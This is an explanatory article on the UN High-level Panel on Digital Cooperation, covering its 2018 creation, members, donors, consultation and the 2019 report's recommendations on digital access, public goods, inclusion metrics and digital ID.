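# The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation and its report "The Age of Digital Interdependence"

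## Why did the UN set up a panel on digital cooperation in 2018?

In July 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 20 people to the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (the Panel) to advise him on how the world should cooperate over digital technology. Its co-chairs were Melinda Gates of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and Jack Ma of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The Panel's work ended with its only report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019). The Panel defined "digital cooperation" broadly, as ways of working together on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology to maximize its benefits and minimize its harms. Over the next seven years, the UN set up a technology office and two bodies on artificial intelligence (AI), and adopted a global agreement on digital matters. Each has some connection to the Panel's proposals, but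 the strength of that connection is debatable, partly because some of the ideas were older than the Panel.

When Guterres announced the Panel on 12 July 2018, he said that digital technology was changing economies and societies "at warp speed" and that the UN could offer a unique platform for dialogue about it (IISD, 2018). A UN fact sheet published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, gave the reason that existing international cooperation was "unequal to the challenges". In September, Guterres described the Panel to the General Assembly as "a dialogue platform for all key actors" (Digital Watch, *References to digital policy made by the UN Secretary General*, 2021).

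### What a high-level panel is

A Secretary-General can set up a high-level panel more or less alone, choosing its members, setting its terms of reference and receiving its report. Member states did not vote on the Panel's creation, membership or conclusions. Its members served in a personal capacity, so a sitting minister such as Norway's Nikolai Astrup could endorse a recommendation without committing Norway to it.

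This makes a panel quick, and it lets a Secretary-General seat company executives beside ministers, which is awkward to arrange in a negotiation between states. It also means that the panel's advice is not binding. Guterres could act on some proposals himself, for example by opening a consultation or appointing an envoy. But new rules for states needed the states' agreement, and companies would change their behaviour only if they chose to or a legislature compelled them. Under its terms of reference, the Panel was only to contribute to "the broader public debate" and support member states in their own consultations.

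### Multilateral and multi-stakeholder governance

Including executives, engineers and campaigners alongside ministers is a political choice because people disagree about who should govern the internet. Under multilateral governance, governments decide, while multi-stakeholder governance also involves companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups, sometimes as equals and sometimes only as consultants to governments. Defenders of the multilateral model say that only governments can make law, and that the UN gives a small country without a technology industry a seat and a vote. Defenders of the multi-stakeholder model argue that private firms and engineers build and run most of the network, so rules written without them may not work, and that governments acting alone may use the rules to control speech. Critics of the multi-stakeholder model reply that open meetings favour those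 who can afford to attend.

Governments have been arguing at the UN about internet governance since the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva on 10–12 December 2003 and in Tunis on 16–18 November 2005. The texts from both phases appear in *WSIS outcome documents Geneva 2003* (2005), published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The most contentious issue was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit that coordinates domain names and internet addresses and that then worked under an agreement with the US government. A number of governments wanted to move oversight of that system to an intergovernmental body, but the United States did not. The Geneva phase could not settle internet governance (ITU, 2006), and the question went to Tunis.

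Between the two meetings, then Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed a Working Group on Internet Governance, a precedent for the Panel. Its members had no power over anyone, but governments took up their definition of internet governance as the shared principles, norms, rules and programmes that governments, companies and civil society develop "in their respective roles".

The *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society*, the closing text of the World Summit on the Information Society in November 2005, was a compromise over how the internet should be run. In it, governments asked for "multilateral, transparent and democratic" management, with the full participation of companies and civil society. They called policy authority over the internet "the sovereign right of States", but two paragraphs later asked for a multi-stakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels". Supporters of either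 approach could therefore cite the text. ICANN stayed effectively in charge, as the legal news service JURIST noted at the time in *Tunis Commitment* (2005).

The bargain produced the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and a promise of "enhanced cooperation". The IGF is an annual meeting, open to everyone, with a mandate to discuss policy, exchange good practice and advise. It cannot make binding rules, supervise another institution or run any part of the network. BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide* argues that governments designed it this way to protect the powers of existing bodies and keep the forum open. Enhanced cooperation was meant to be a process that would let governments carry out their role in international internet policy "on an equal footing", without involving them in day-to-day technical operations. Governments never agreed on what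 that promise required of them.

The following decade did little to resolve it. In 2012 states met in Dubai to revise the ITU's telecommunications treaty for the first time since 1988. Digital Watch's *2015 UN GGE Report* describes the result as a stalemate, with 89 countries signing the new rules and the remaining ITU members still bound by the old ones. From May 2013 to May 2014, a UN working group of 22 member states and 20 invitees from outside government tried to define how enhanced cooperation should work. Its chair reported that "the complexity and political sensitivity of the topic" had prevented it from finalising recommendations. A second working group also failed, and BTW Media's *Enhanced Cooperation* finds that neither the UN's digital agreement of 2024 nor the summit's 20-year review in 2025 created the missing institution.

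NetMundial was the multi-stakeholder camp's best evidence that governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups could agree on a text together. The Brazilian government hosted the meeting in São Paulo in April 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. The participants finished a common statement of principles in two days, though it was not binding and a few governments distanced themselves from it. The Panel later listed NetMundial among the initiatives that had called for stronger cooperation, and drew on its experience for the operating principles it proposed. Fadi Chehadé, who ran ICANN in 2014, was a member of the Panel.

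Given this record, the appeal of an appointed panel is clear, since a formal negotiation on the same questions would probably have reopened the Tunis argument immediately.

### The problem as the Panel framed it

The Panel thought the world already had many forums for digital cooperation. It wrote that the UN had identified 680 "distinct mechanisms related to digital cooperation" in 2015, and that there were more than a thousand by 2019. Many worked well on technical matters, but they dealt badly with questions about the social, economic and ethical effects of digital technology, such as when a conversation on social media becomes incitement to violence, or how to limit cyber weapons that individuals as well as states can own.

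The rise from 680 to a thousand mechanisms may reflect wider counting as much as real growth, because the two numbers come from different databases. The first comes from the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Mapping of international Internet public policy issues* (2015), for which the commission's secretariat sorted "over 680" entries into 41 issues. The entries include treaties, court judgements, conferences, training programmes and research projects. They are not all distinct, since some, such as the IGF, appear under several issues, and the compilers said that the list was not exhaustive. The second number comes from a database that Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* describes as covering over 1,000 digital mechanisms. Jovan Kurbalija collaborated on the 2015 mapping and was later one of the two executive directors of the Panel's secretariat.

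The underlying complaint is more convincing than the numbers. The Panel wrote that with so many overlapping bodies there was "no simple entry point", which was hardest on small firms, marginalised groups and developing countries with little money or expertise. A ministry with two officials for digital policy cannot follow hundreds of processes and may not know which ones matter.

The members set this alongside five other gaps:

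- Digital issues ranked low on political agendas. Only in 2018 did a Secretary-General open the IGF in person.
- Technical and standard-setting bodies often left out small and developing countries, women, indigenous communities, the young, the old and people with disabilities, or invited them without the means to take part properly.
- Separate institutions handled parts of the same question. One body might treat data as a matter of technical standards, another as trade and a third as human rights.
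- Reliable evidence was scarce. Estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime ran from $600 billion to $6 trillion, and forecasts of the AI market in 2025 from $60 billion to $17 trillion.
- Governments, companies and civil society did not trust one another enough to work together.

The Panel saw the UN itself as part of the problem. Some agencies had stretched their mandates to cover digital issues that fitted no agency's mandate, which caused "overlaps and friction", and outsiders struggled to tell the UN's many technology forums apart.

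Parts of this diagnosis were familiar. In 2005, governments at the World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis had written that many cross-cutting issues were "not adequately addressed by the current mechanisms". But the Tunis debate was about the internet, while the Panel's broader subject ranged from mobile money and digital identity to autonomous weapons. To resolve the old dispute between multilateral and multi-stakeholder cooperation, the Panel proposed strengthening the first and complementing it with the second.

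### Guterres's own strategy

The Panel was part of a wider UN effort on new technologies. Guterres had named frontier technologies as a core priority in a January 2018 speech, according to the Global Observatory, and that September he issued the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies*. Fabrizio Hochschild, then the UN's Assistant Secretary-General for Strategic Coordination, presented it to member states in October as the UN system's first internal strategy on the subject, according to IISD's *UN Member States Call for Technology Governance*.

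Guterres was giving UN staff internal guidance on how to deal with AI, biotechnology, new materials and robotics, a wider field than the Panel's. He asked them to defend the values of the UN Charter, to be inclusive and transparent, to work with partners, to build on existing mandates and to stay humble, since many people in industry and some governments did not see the UN as an obvious place to discuss technology. He made four commitments: to train and equip the UN's own staff, to speak out more about the benefits and risks of new technology, to support talks on norms and cooperation, and to help governments build expertise. He insisted that this was "not a new mandate", presumably to reassure member states, which decide the UN's mandates.

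The Panel came under the commitment on norms and cooperation. Guterres wrote there that he "will launch" it, although he had appointed it two months earlier, most likely because the text was mostly finished before July. He also wrote that he "may consider" appointing a Technology Envoy after the Panel had done its work. So he already had in mind the best-known post associated with the Panel before its members had proposed anything.

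### The terms of reference and what they ruled out

The one-page *Terms of Reference of the Panel* required members of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to identify good practice, gaps and trends, raise awareness among policymakers and the public, and recommend "effective, inclusive, accountable systems of digital cooperation". They were to serve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 development targets that UN member states had set for 2030, and to support progress on themes "including" inclusive finance, employment, trade and cross-border data flows. The word "including" left the list of themes open, and the Panel used that room to make recommendations on human rights, security and AI, which the document does not mention.

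The Panel had nine months for its work. In APC's *Open letter on the establishment of the UN Secretary General's High-Level Panel*, a group of civil society organisations doubted that this was realistic for so wide a brief, though they also hoped the Panel could connect UN processes that ran separately. The United Nations' *Secretary-General appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018) is dated 12 July 2018, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Secretary General's panel on digital cooperation highlights need to examine how* (2019) dates the report 10 June 2019, eleven months later and about nine months after the Panel's first meeting in September. The Panel had time to consult widely, which it did, but not to do much original research or to test a proposal with governments until they agreed to it.

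Paragraph 8 constrained the Panel most. It required the Panel to avoid duplicating existing forums and to "fully respect" UN structures and the "prerogatives" of states, engineers and industry. Read strictly, this excluded a new regulator with authority over technology companies, a transfer of ICANN's functions to the UN, or a body that would replace the IGF. This was awkward for the members, who had to explain why existing arrangements were failing without reducing the role of the institutions involved. The three governance models they eventually proposed all built on existing arrangements, and none included the power to issue binding rules.

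Donors funded the panel's work through a small temporary secretariat, so governments did not have to approve a budget. Because the secretariat was temporary, no permanent staff would remain to press for the recommendations after the report was published.

### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

The first to do so was Guterres, who released his response on 11 June 2020, according to Digital Watch.

| Date | Step |
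|---|---|
| July 2018 | Guterres appoints the Panel |
| September 2018 | Guterres issues the Strategy on New Technologies; the Panel first meets, in New York |
| June 2019 | The Panel publishes "The Age of Digital Interdependence" |
| June 2020 | Guterres issues the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation |
| January 2021 | Guterres names his first Envoy on Technology |
| October 2023 | Guterres sets up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence |
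| September 2024 | Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| January 2025 | The Envoy's office becomes the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| December 2025 | Member states conclude the 20-year review of WSIS |
| July 2026 | The Global Dialogue meets for the first time |

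## Who sat on the Panel, who paid for it and whom did it consult?

The terms of reference asked for 20 "eminent leaders", balanced by gender, age, region and expertise. Guterres chose the members himself, and the UN disclosed little about how. According to the UN's *Fact Sheet* on the Panel, he "invited 20 independent experts" from fields related to technology and policy, several of them under 35.

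The 20 members included the co-chairs, Gates and Ma. The two heads of the secretariat also had seats *ex officio* (because of their jobs), which is presumably why World Politics Review, a foreign affairs magazine, counted "22 luminaries".

### The members

The table sorts the members by their main occupation when Guterres appointed them.

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Serving ministers | Mohammed Al Gergawi (United Arab Emirates), Nikolai Astrup (Norway), Bogolo Kenewendo (Botswana), Doris Leuthard (Switzerland) |
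| Former minister | Marina Kaljurand (Estonia) |
| Business | Jack Ma (China; Alibaba), Vint Cerf (United States; Google), Kira Radinsky (Israel; eBay), Fadi Chehadé (United States; private equity), Sophie Soowon Eom (South Korea; AI start-ups), Marina Kolesnik (Russia; entrepreneur), Akaliza Keza Ntwari (Rwanda; entrepreneur and technology advocate) |
| Universities and research | Yuichiro Anzai (Japan), Cathy Mulligan (United Kingdom), Edson Prestes (Brazil), Jean Tirole (France) |
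| Charities and civil society | Melinda Gates (United States), Isabel Guerrero Pulgar (Chile), Nanjira Sambuli (Kenya), Dhananjayan Sriskandarajah (Australia) |

The sorting is rough because several people belonged in more than one group. Cerf worked for Google, but he had also co-designed TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic, and chaired ICANN's board from 2000 to 2007. Chehadé ran ICANN until 2016 and then joined ABRY, a private equity firm that invests in media, communications and digital businesses. So two of the seven business members had worked inside the multi-stakeholder system. Cerf would later take a leading role at the IGF.

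The other members had varied backgrounds, according to the biographies on the UN's *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* page. Kaljurand had twice been Estonia's expert in UN talks on how states should behave in cyberspace. Guerrero Pulgar had been the World Bank's vice-president for South Asia, with a $39 billion portfolio. Sambuli worked on digital equality at the World Wide Web Foundation, a charity that campaigns for affordable access to the web. Tirole won the 2014 Nobel prize in economics for his work on market power and regulation, so he was probably the member best equipped to advise on dominant companies.

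A few members changed jobs during the Panel's work. Astrup, Norway's minister of international development, became its minister of digitalisation. Leuthard left the Swiss government. Sriskandarajah moved from CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, to the charity Oxfam GB.

By nationality, six members came from Europe (counting Russia), three each from the United States, East Asia and Africa, two each from the Middle East and Latin America, and one from Australia. South and Southeast Asia had no members, although one of the secretariat's heads was Indian. Eleven of the 20 members were women.

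### The secretariat

Amandeep Singh Gill and Jovan Kurbalija of Serbia shared the post of executive director. NDTV described Gill as a senior Indian diplomat, and he later became the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. Kurbalija had worked on the UN's 2015 mapping.

The Internet Governance Forum's *Annexes* (2019), a copy of the annexes to the Panel's report, lists 13 staff members, including the two directors and three interns. One staff member, Chengetai Masango, was on loan from the IGF's secretariat from July to October 2018. The team worked from New York and Geneva.

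Each co-chair also had personal aides, called "sherpas" in diplomatic slang, to do preparatory work. Gates had two and Ma had four. The Panel listed none for the other 18 members, so the co-chairs may well have had more capacity than their colleagues to read drafts and propose wording.

### The donors

Thirteen donors gave money or help in kind:

- Eight governments: China, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Norway, Qatar, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.
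- Four foundations: the Robert Bosch Stiftung, the Ford Foundation, the Global Challenges Foundation (a Swedish foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks) and the UN Foundation (a charity that supports the UN).
- The IGF's secretariat, whose contribution presumably included Masango's time.

The Panel did not publish how much each donor gave, so outsiders cannot tell whether one donor paid most of the cost. No company, including Alibaba, is on the donor list, and neither is the Gates Foundation. The list also has no G7 government and no government from Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

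Five of the eight donor governments had a national on the Panel, and three of those nationals, Astrup, Leuthard and Al Gergawi, were ministers when Guterres appointed them. This overlap looks uncomfortable, though it is difficult to see what common position the donors could have bought, because China and the Nordic governments have long disagreed about how much control states should have over the internet. The funding is more likely to have affected who had the secretariat's attention, but the published record does not show whether it did.

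Companies did help with the consultation. In a separate list, the Panel thanked its "partners" for assistance with engagement, including the Chinese firms Alibaba and JD.com, the Indian firm Infosys, Nokia and Verizon Wireless. It also listed the digital rights groups Access Now and APC, universities, UN agencies and governments, including those of Benin and Kazakhstan. The Panel did not say what each partner provided.

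### The consultation

The members met in person three times, in September 2018, January 2019 and April 2019, and held several virtual meetings. With so few meetings, the secretariat presumably did much of the consultation.

The Panel consulted in two phases. In the autumn of 2018 it collected concerns and ideas, which fed into nine "enablers of digital cooperation" that it set out halfway through its work. In the spring of 2019 it went back to stakeholders and asked them to criticise its draft recommendations, a step it called "road-testing".

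The Panel counted 125 activities in all:

| Activity | Number |
|---|---|
| Digital policy events attended | 44 |
| Briefings for particular communities | 28 |
| Virtual meetings with subject experts | 22 |
| Visits to digital hubs and capitals | 11 |
| Thematic workshops | 10 |
| Town hall meetings open to the public | 10 |

So more than a third of the total was attendance at policy events. This was partly deliberate, because the Panel wanted to avoid "consultation fatigue" among people whom other bodies were already consulting. The workshops covered subjects such as data, digital health and security in more depth. According to the UN press release on the report's launch, Panel members and staff also made study visits to technology hubs in China, India, Israel, Kenya and Silicon Valley.

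The Panel also invited written contributions from anyone. The call ran from October 2018 to January 2019 and drew submissions from 167 stakeholders. There was an informal opinion survey as well.

The Panel says it engaged with more than 4,000 people, from 104 states, 80 international organisations, 203 companies, 125 civil society organisations, 33 technical organisations and 188 think tanks and academic institutions. The total is not a good measure of influence, because the Panel seems to have counted people who attended a briefing the same as people who criticised a draft in detail. On these figures, it heard from considerably more companies than civil society organisations.

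The more revealing data concern about 1,200 "core participants", a term the Panel did not define. Of these, 40% were women and only 3% were under 30, which is about 36 people. By region, the shares were:

| Region | Share of core participants |
|---|---|
| North America | 20% |
| Europe | 19% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 13% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8% |
| South and Central Asia | 7% |
| Southeast and East Asia | 7% |
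| Middle East | 4% |

The remaining 22% had a global remit. Of the participants with a regional base, exactly half came from North America and Europe. Only 14% of all core participants came from South, Central, Southeast and East Asia, where more than half of the world's people live.

The Panel published its consultation figures and acknowledged that it "did not wholly avoid a skew towards male and Western voices". It said that bringing the "digital native" generation into policymaking was a particular challenge. It added that its results compared favourably with many similar exercises in the technology sector, but gave no figures for those. The result for young people is the most awkward, because the terms of reference had singled out "youth and women" as groups whose participation the Panel should help to improve. The Panel's 20 members, chosen by Guterres, were a more balanced group than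 the people it consulted.

The consultation's clearest effect on the report is an annex of 14 principles and 10 functions for digital cooperation, which the Panel drew from stakeholders' suggestions and earlier initiatives. The principles include making decisions as locally as possible, keeping processes open and avoiding "centralised top-down control". Much of this was already familiar in the internet governance community, so the consultation may have confirmed what the members already thought as much as it informed them.

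The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group at Georgia Tech, called the two public meetings it knew of "a good initiative", but conceded that many people in its community had not bothered to take part.

### How the members handled disagreement

The Panel's members, who included ministers, executives and campaigners, endorsed the report as a whole but stated that they had not been unanimous on every recommendation. They left some of their differences visible in the text.

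Panel members disagreed substantively about digital identity systems, and the report records more than one view. They also could not agree on a single model for governing digital technology, so they described three and recommended that the Secretary-General start a consultation with those options as a starting point.

There is a good case for offering options rather than claiming a consensus. The members could not bind anyone, so a false consensus would have gained them little, and governments that later took up the question at least knew what made it difficult. But offering options also made the report less forceful. Guterres had appointed the members to advise him, and they gave him a list of options on a question governments had failed to settle since 2005.

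Readers also had to guess who held which position. A columnist for APC, an international network of civil society groups that work on internet access and rights, saw several divides behind the failure to choose a model: between governments and corporations, between multilateral and multi-stakeholder ideals, and among authoritarian, democratic and libertarian approaches. The most important, he wrote, was "perhaps" the divide between internet insiders and people used to conventional diplomacy. His explanation is plausible, but it is an inference.

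### Were technology executives advising on their own regulation?

When Guterres appointed the Panel, Ma was executive chairman of Alibaba, Cerf was a vice-president of Google and Radinsky was director of data science at eBay. Chehadé's firm invested in digital businesses, and he sat on two corporate boards. The Panel's recommendations would touch on online trade, payments, data, social media and AI, in which those companies had a lot of money at stake. The terms of reference contained no rule on declaring interests or standing aside when a discussion affected a member's employer.

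Ma also had his own cause, an online trading system called the "Electronic World Trade Platform" that would help small businesses sell abroad. He had called for it in 2016 through a taskforce on small firms that he chaired for the B20, the business forum attached to the G20 group of large economies. Two years later he co-chaired the Panel, whose terms of reference named trade and cross-border data flows among its themes.

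The report itself contains the best evidence for the objection. The members praised Alipay, a payment system, and Taobao, an online marketplace, both of which came out of Alibaba. The notes to those passages cite work by the Luohan Academy, a research institute launched in 2018, and a book on Alibaba's success.

The Academy has close links to Alibaba. Its *Digital Technology Is a Key to Broad-Based Prosperity* used figures from Taobao and Tmall, which Alibaba owns and operates, to support the finding that shoppers in remote Chinese regions had "equal access" to a variety of goods. Alibaba's news site, Alizila, publicised the underlying paper in *Digital Technology a Must for Inclusive Growth* when the Academy presented it at Davos in early 2019. It then interviewed the Academy's director, Chen Long, for *China's Digital Evolution Can Be Model for Others*. Alizila listed among the main findings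 that China could serve as a model of development and that "fear-based arguments" about digital technology were counterproductive.

Ma made a similar argument when the Panel launched its report in June 2019. According to UN News' *UN makes 'declaration of digital interdependence', with release of tech report*, he attributed most fears about the internet to developed economies that wanted to "hold on to yesterday". He offered his own company as an example of inclusive globalisation, where women made up half of the most effective sellers among 10 million small businesses. Alizila also covered the launch in *Ma, Gates-Led UN Panel Releases 'Digital Cooperation' Report*.

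The praise may still be true. The Luohan Academy's paper had three Nobel laureates among its co-authors, and the Academy committed itself to "operating independently". Tirole, the Panel's own Nobel-winning economist, was not on the Academy's academic committee. But Alibaba data chosen and analysed by an institute with close ties to Alibaba is weak support for a claim about the company's social benefits, and weaker still in a report that its chairman co-signed. The Panel's members could have cited an unconnected study or left Alibaba out. The annex identified Ma as Alibaba's chairman, so the interest was not secret.

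### What counts on the other side

The UN's standard defence was that members served in a personal capacity, "not as representatives of their affiliated institutions". This is more convincing for ministers than for executives, because even when executives speak only for themselves, their careers, and usually the value of their shares, depend on how governments treat their companies.

The Panel's membership is a stronger defence. Only three of the 20 members worked for large technology companies, and none worked for Facebook or Twitter, the companies most exposed to the argument about harmful content. Sambuli and Sriskandarajah came from campaigning organisations, and Tirole had spent much of his career studying how to regulate powerful firms. Gates is harder to classify. The Internet Governance Project introduced her as "Melinda Gates from Microsoft". She had left the company in 1996, but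 her family's fortune came from it.

The members did criticise companies. The declaration that opens the report lists "exploitative behaviour by companies" among the dangers of the digital age. World Politics Review noted that the members also wrote about the loss of personal privacy to both giant corporations and governments. They asked social media companies to work with governments, civil society and human rights experts on complaints about their services, and wanted humans to be accountable for decisions made by AI systems.

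These demands are mild, and the dangers listed in the members' declaration also include "regulation that stifles innovation and trade", a complaint that industry often makes. UN News reported this as "the stifling of necessary regulation", which is almost the opposite. At the launch, Gates said that technology companies were coming together to govern themselves but that "smart regulation" was needed too.

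The report's mildness probably owes more to the Panel's design than to the votes of its seven executives. The terms of reference already protected industry's prerogatives, and an early UN fact sheet also promised that the Panel would not seek "to create new structures or treaties". Guterres's office had therefore ruled out the measures that companies would have disliked most before Ma or Cerf attended a meeting. A panel of 20 academics under the same terms would also have struggled to propose a regulator.

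The Panel was designed this way because, according to UN News, Guterres wanted input from industry alongside governments, academia and civil society. The usual multi-stakeholder argument justifies including executives, but it is less clear that it justifies making one of them co-chair.

### What critics said at the time

Little criticism was published on this exact point. The APC columnist came closest, writing after the report came out in 2019. He worried about the Panel's balance, since its chairs came from "the corporate and philanthropic sides of Big IT" and its membership was "largely made up of digital insiders". Yet he had liked the idea of the Panel from the start. He thought small groups whose members speak as individuals could get past the stale arguments of formal UN talks, and he pointed to the global commissions of the 1980s, such as the Brundtland Commission, which popularised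 sustainable development. He also recalled that some had criticised the Panel for including people from outside the usual internet governance circle.

He also objected that the three governance models were so complex that only participants with "big resources" could easily navigate them. If he was right, the proposals could favour large companies and rich governments even if every Panel member had been impartial. The criticism is fair, because the Panel itself had complained that small countries could not follow the existing forums.

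The Internet Governance Project considered high-level panels ineffective in general, and thought that famous names only created the impression of influence. It objected to commissions appointed from above and wanted any new process to grow out of the internet community. Since companies also take part in that community, this was hardly a complaint about business influence. World Politics Review doubted that a divided world would listen to the Panel at all.

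The UN Foundation, one of the Panel's donors, praised the Panel in *welcome to the age of digital interdependence* as a group ranging from "a global business magnate" to "a digital rights activist".

Neither the co-chairs nor the UN seems to have directly answered the charge of a conflict of interest. In the Roadmap of June 2020, the UN repeated that the members had served in their personal capacities and called them "an unprecedented mix of disciplines and sectors". The members did come from varied disciplines and sectors, but that does not explain why they relied on the Luohan Academy for evidence about Alibaba.

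## What did the report recommend on access, human rights and security?

In the opening chapter of its report, the Panel invited governments, companies and civil society to commit to a "Declaration of Digital Interdependence", a text of about half a page. Its central claim is that no single person, institution, company or government "can or should" manage digital technology alone. Few people would dispute the practical point that no one can, but a government that wants full control of the internet within its borders would reject the political claim that no one should. The Declaration sets no duties and has no procedure for signing, so committing to it would have required very little of a government or company.

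### The nine values

The Panel's argument for cooperation starts from the fact that data, content and attacks cross borders, so one country's or company's choices affect people elsewhere. Governments, companies, engineers and civil society therefore have to work together, but they want different things, so the Panel looked for common ground in nine values:

- inclusiveness: equal opportunity, and leaving no one behind;
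- respect: for human rights, dignity, diversity, personal data, and national and international law;
- human-centredness: benefits to people, who stay responsible for decisions;
- human flourishing: sustainable growth, the social good and self-realisation;
- transparency: open access to information and operations;
- collaboration: open standards and systems that work together;
- accessibility: affordable, simple and reliable devices and services;
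- sustainability: a zero-carbon, zero-waste economy;
- harmony: uses of technology that earn trust and do not worsen conflicts.

The Panel thought values mattered most where law had little reach, for example while engineers were still inventing a technology or when nobody could predict its long-term effects. It suggested that software developers might adopt a professional code like doctors' Hippocratic Oath, and that companies could build the values into risk assessments, staff incentives and outside audits.

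The list is less useful as a guide to hard choices, because the Panel did not rank the values or say what to do when they conflict. "Respect" covers both national and international law, which conflict when a government shuts down the internet during a protest under its own statutes. The list also differs in the executive summary, which gives only seven examples of shared values, lists human rights and international law separately, and leaves out harmony. APC's columnist quoted that shorter version and drily summed up the message as everyone working together for the common good.

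### Access for every adult by 2030

In Recommendation 1A, the Panel proposed that every adult have affordable access to digital networks and to digital financial and health services by 2030. Around half the world's population was offline when the report came out. According to UN News, Guterres said at the launch that the internet had begun with "naïve optimism" but inequalities had since grown.

The share of people online in developing countries had risen from 14.5% in 2008 to 45.3% in 2018, but growth was slowing, most of all in the poorest countries. In an index of 84 countries, mobile data had become more expensive relative to income in nearly half. Companies preferred to build in towns, where they earned more on their investment. These figures make the 2030 target look very ambitious. The developing world had gained about three percentage points a year, and to connect everyone by 2030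 it would have needed about four and a half. (The figures cover people of all ages, so the comparison with a target for adults is rough.)

The Panel included financial services because mobile money had already reached people whom banks had ignored. Customers can store and send money by phone even if they live far from a branch, and lenders can use payment history or phone location to assess borrowers who own no property. According to World Bank data, 69% of adults had an account with a financial institution in 2017, up seven percentage points in three years. A billion people without financial services already owned a mobile phone, so the Panel saw room for quick progress. It offered much less evidence on health services, and mostly discussed pooling patients' data for research rather than helping people consult doctors by phone.

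The Panel described several ways to pay for networks. Some countries had universal service funds, which used fees from existing operators to extend coverage. Governments or international organisations could also make an advance market commitment, promising to buy a service once someone had built it, as donors had done for vaccines. In Mankosi, South Africa, a community of 6,000 people had worked with a university to build its own solar-powered network. But the Panel did not estimate the total cost of universal access, define "affordable" or say who should pay.

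### Digital public goods

In Recommendation 1B, the Panel proposed that a broad alliance, including the UN, create a platform for sharing "digital public goods" and pooling data. The Panel used the term for software, data, apps, teaching materials and other content that people can use, adapt and pass on with minimal restrictions. Economists call something a public good when anyone can use it without charge and without leaving less for others. Software fits this definition well because copying a program does not take it away from anyone.

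The Panel argued that a government that wants a payment or identity system could save effort by adapting existing code rather than commissioning its own, but that there was no "go to" place to find such code. Its main model was India Stack, a set of government-managed standards for payments and identity on which companies had built new services. India had added 300 million bank accounts in three years.

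The Panel also supported pooling data because governments often lacked basic facts about their own people. Only 73% of children under five had their births registered. In sub-Saharan Africa, just 11 countries had poverty data from surveys conducted after 2015. The Panel also said that combining patient records had played a crucial part in containing the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It wanted rules on access, privacy and security for any shared data, and thought anonymised data less sensitive than the personal data that companies collect. It still recognised that people could be re-identified from datasets, and elsewhere asked for standards to limit this.

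Global Partners Digital, which had helped with the consultation, objected in *The UN Secretary General's High-Level Panel report on Digital Cooperation* (2019) that "digital public goods" and "digital inclusion" were loosely defined and that people understood them in different ways. This seems right, because the Panel left it to the future alliances to set minimum criteria for what counts as a digital public good. Governments therefore had to decide whether to join before they knew exactly what they would be sharing.

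### Women, marginalised groups and metrics

In Recommendation 1C, the Panel asked companies, civil society, governments, development banks and the UN to adopt "specific policies" for the digital inclusion of women and marginalised groups. Globally, an estimated 12% more men than women used the internet. Cheaper connections alone would probably not close that gap, because in many places it persisted even after women's incomes and education had improved. The Panel inferred that social attitudes were partly responsible and suggested publicity campaigns to change them. It also wanted women and marginalised groups to help design and evaluate projects.

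Devices were often hard for elderly people and people with disabilities to use, and indigenous people found little content in their own languages.

The Panel made its more concrete demands in the commentary rather than in the recommendation itself. It asked technology companies to employ and promote more women, include women when setting terms of service, and act against online harassment. At the launch, Gates said that female entrepreneurs received only 6% of venture capital for digital start-ups, UN News reported.

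Recommendation 1D called for an agreed set of metrics for digital inclusion, with separate figures for women and men. The UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, other development banks and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) would publish the results in their annual reports. The Panel noted that most countries did not collect data on internet access by sex. The OECD, the G20 and others had started work on measurement, but developing countries had not been involved enough.

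This proposal was arguably the most useful of the four, because without an agreed measure nobody could say whether the world had met the 2030 target in 1A. The Panel suggested measuring gender, health, government services, mobile phone ownership and the use of e-commerce platforms, among other things. Some of these measures track how much people use technology but not whether they benefit from it. The Panel also encouraged development banks to use digital inclusion as a key metric when approving projects, which would have given borrowing governments a financial reason to care about it.

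### Digital ID: a worked example

In the commentary on these four recommendations, the Panel's members also recorded their disagreement over digital identity (digital ID) systems, which let people prove electronically who they are. More than a billion people had no official proof of identity, according to World Bank data the Panel used.

A market trader who has a phone but no identity documents may be unable to open a bank account, register her business, own land, vote or get an electricity connection. If the state enrols her in a digital ID system, a bank can confirm who she is, she can receive payments into an account, and a lender can later use her payment history to offer her a loan. The consulting firm McKinsey studied Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and estimated that digital ID could add between 3% and 13% to their GDP.

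Governments should read the two numbers with care, because the Panel did not explain over what period the gain would arise or what a country would have to do to get it. The GDP figure also covers countries such as the United Kingdom, where most people can already prove who they are, so it does not estimate what the billion people without any official proof of identity would gain. For some of those people, a paper card could provide that proof.

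The same system can also harm the trader. If her bank, clinic and phone company all use one ID, whoever runs the system may be able to connect her records and see where she goes and whom she pays. The Panel warned that governments could use digital ID to target civil society. They could also exclude selected groups from social benefits, which is easier when a benefits office accepts no other proof of identity. A single data breach can expose millions of people, who cannot easily change their names or dates of birth.

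The Panel proposed safeguards against most of these risks. A country should hold a broad national conversation before it introduces digital ID. Enrolment should be voluntary, with workable alternatives for people who opt out, and the state should monitor how the system is used and correct misuse. The Panel pointed governments to ten World Bank principles, open-source code they could adapt, and the experience of Estonia, where people could use their digital ID to access more than 2,000 government services.

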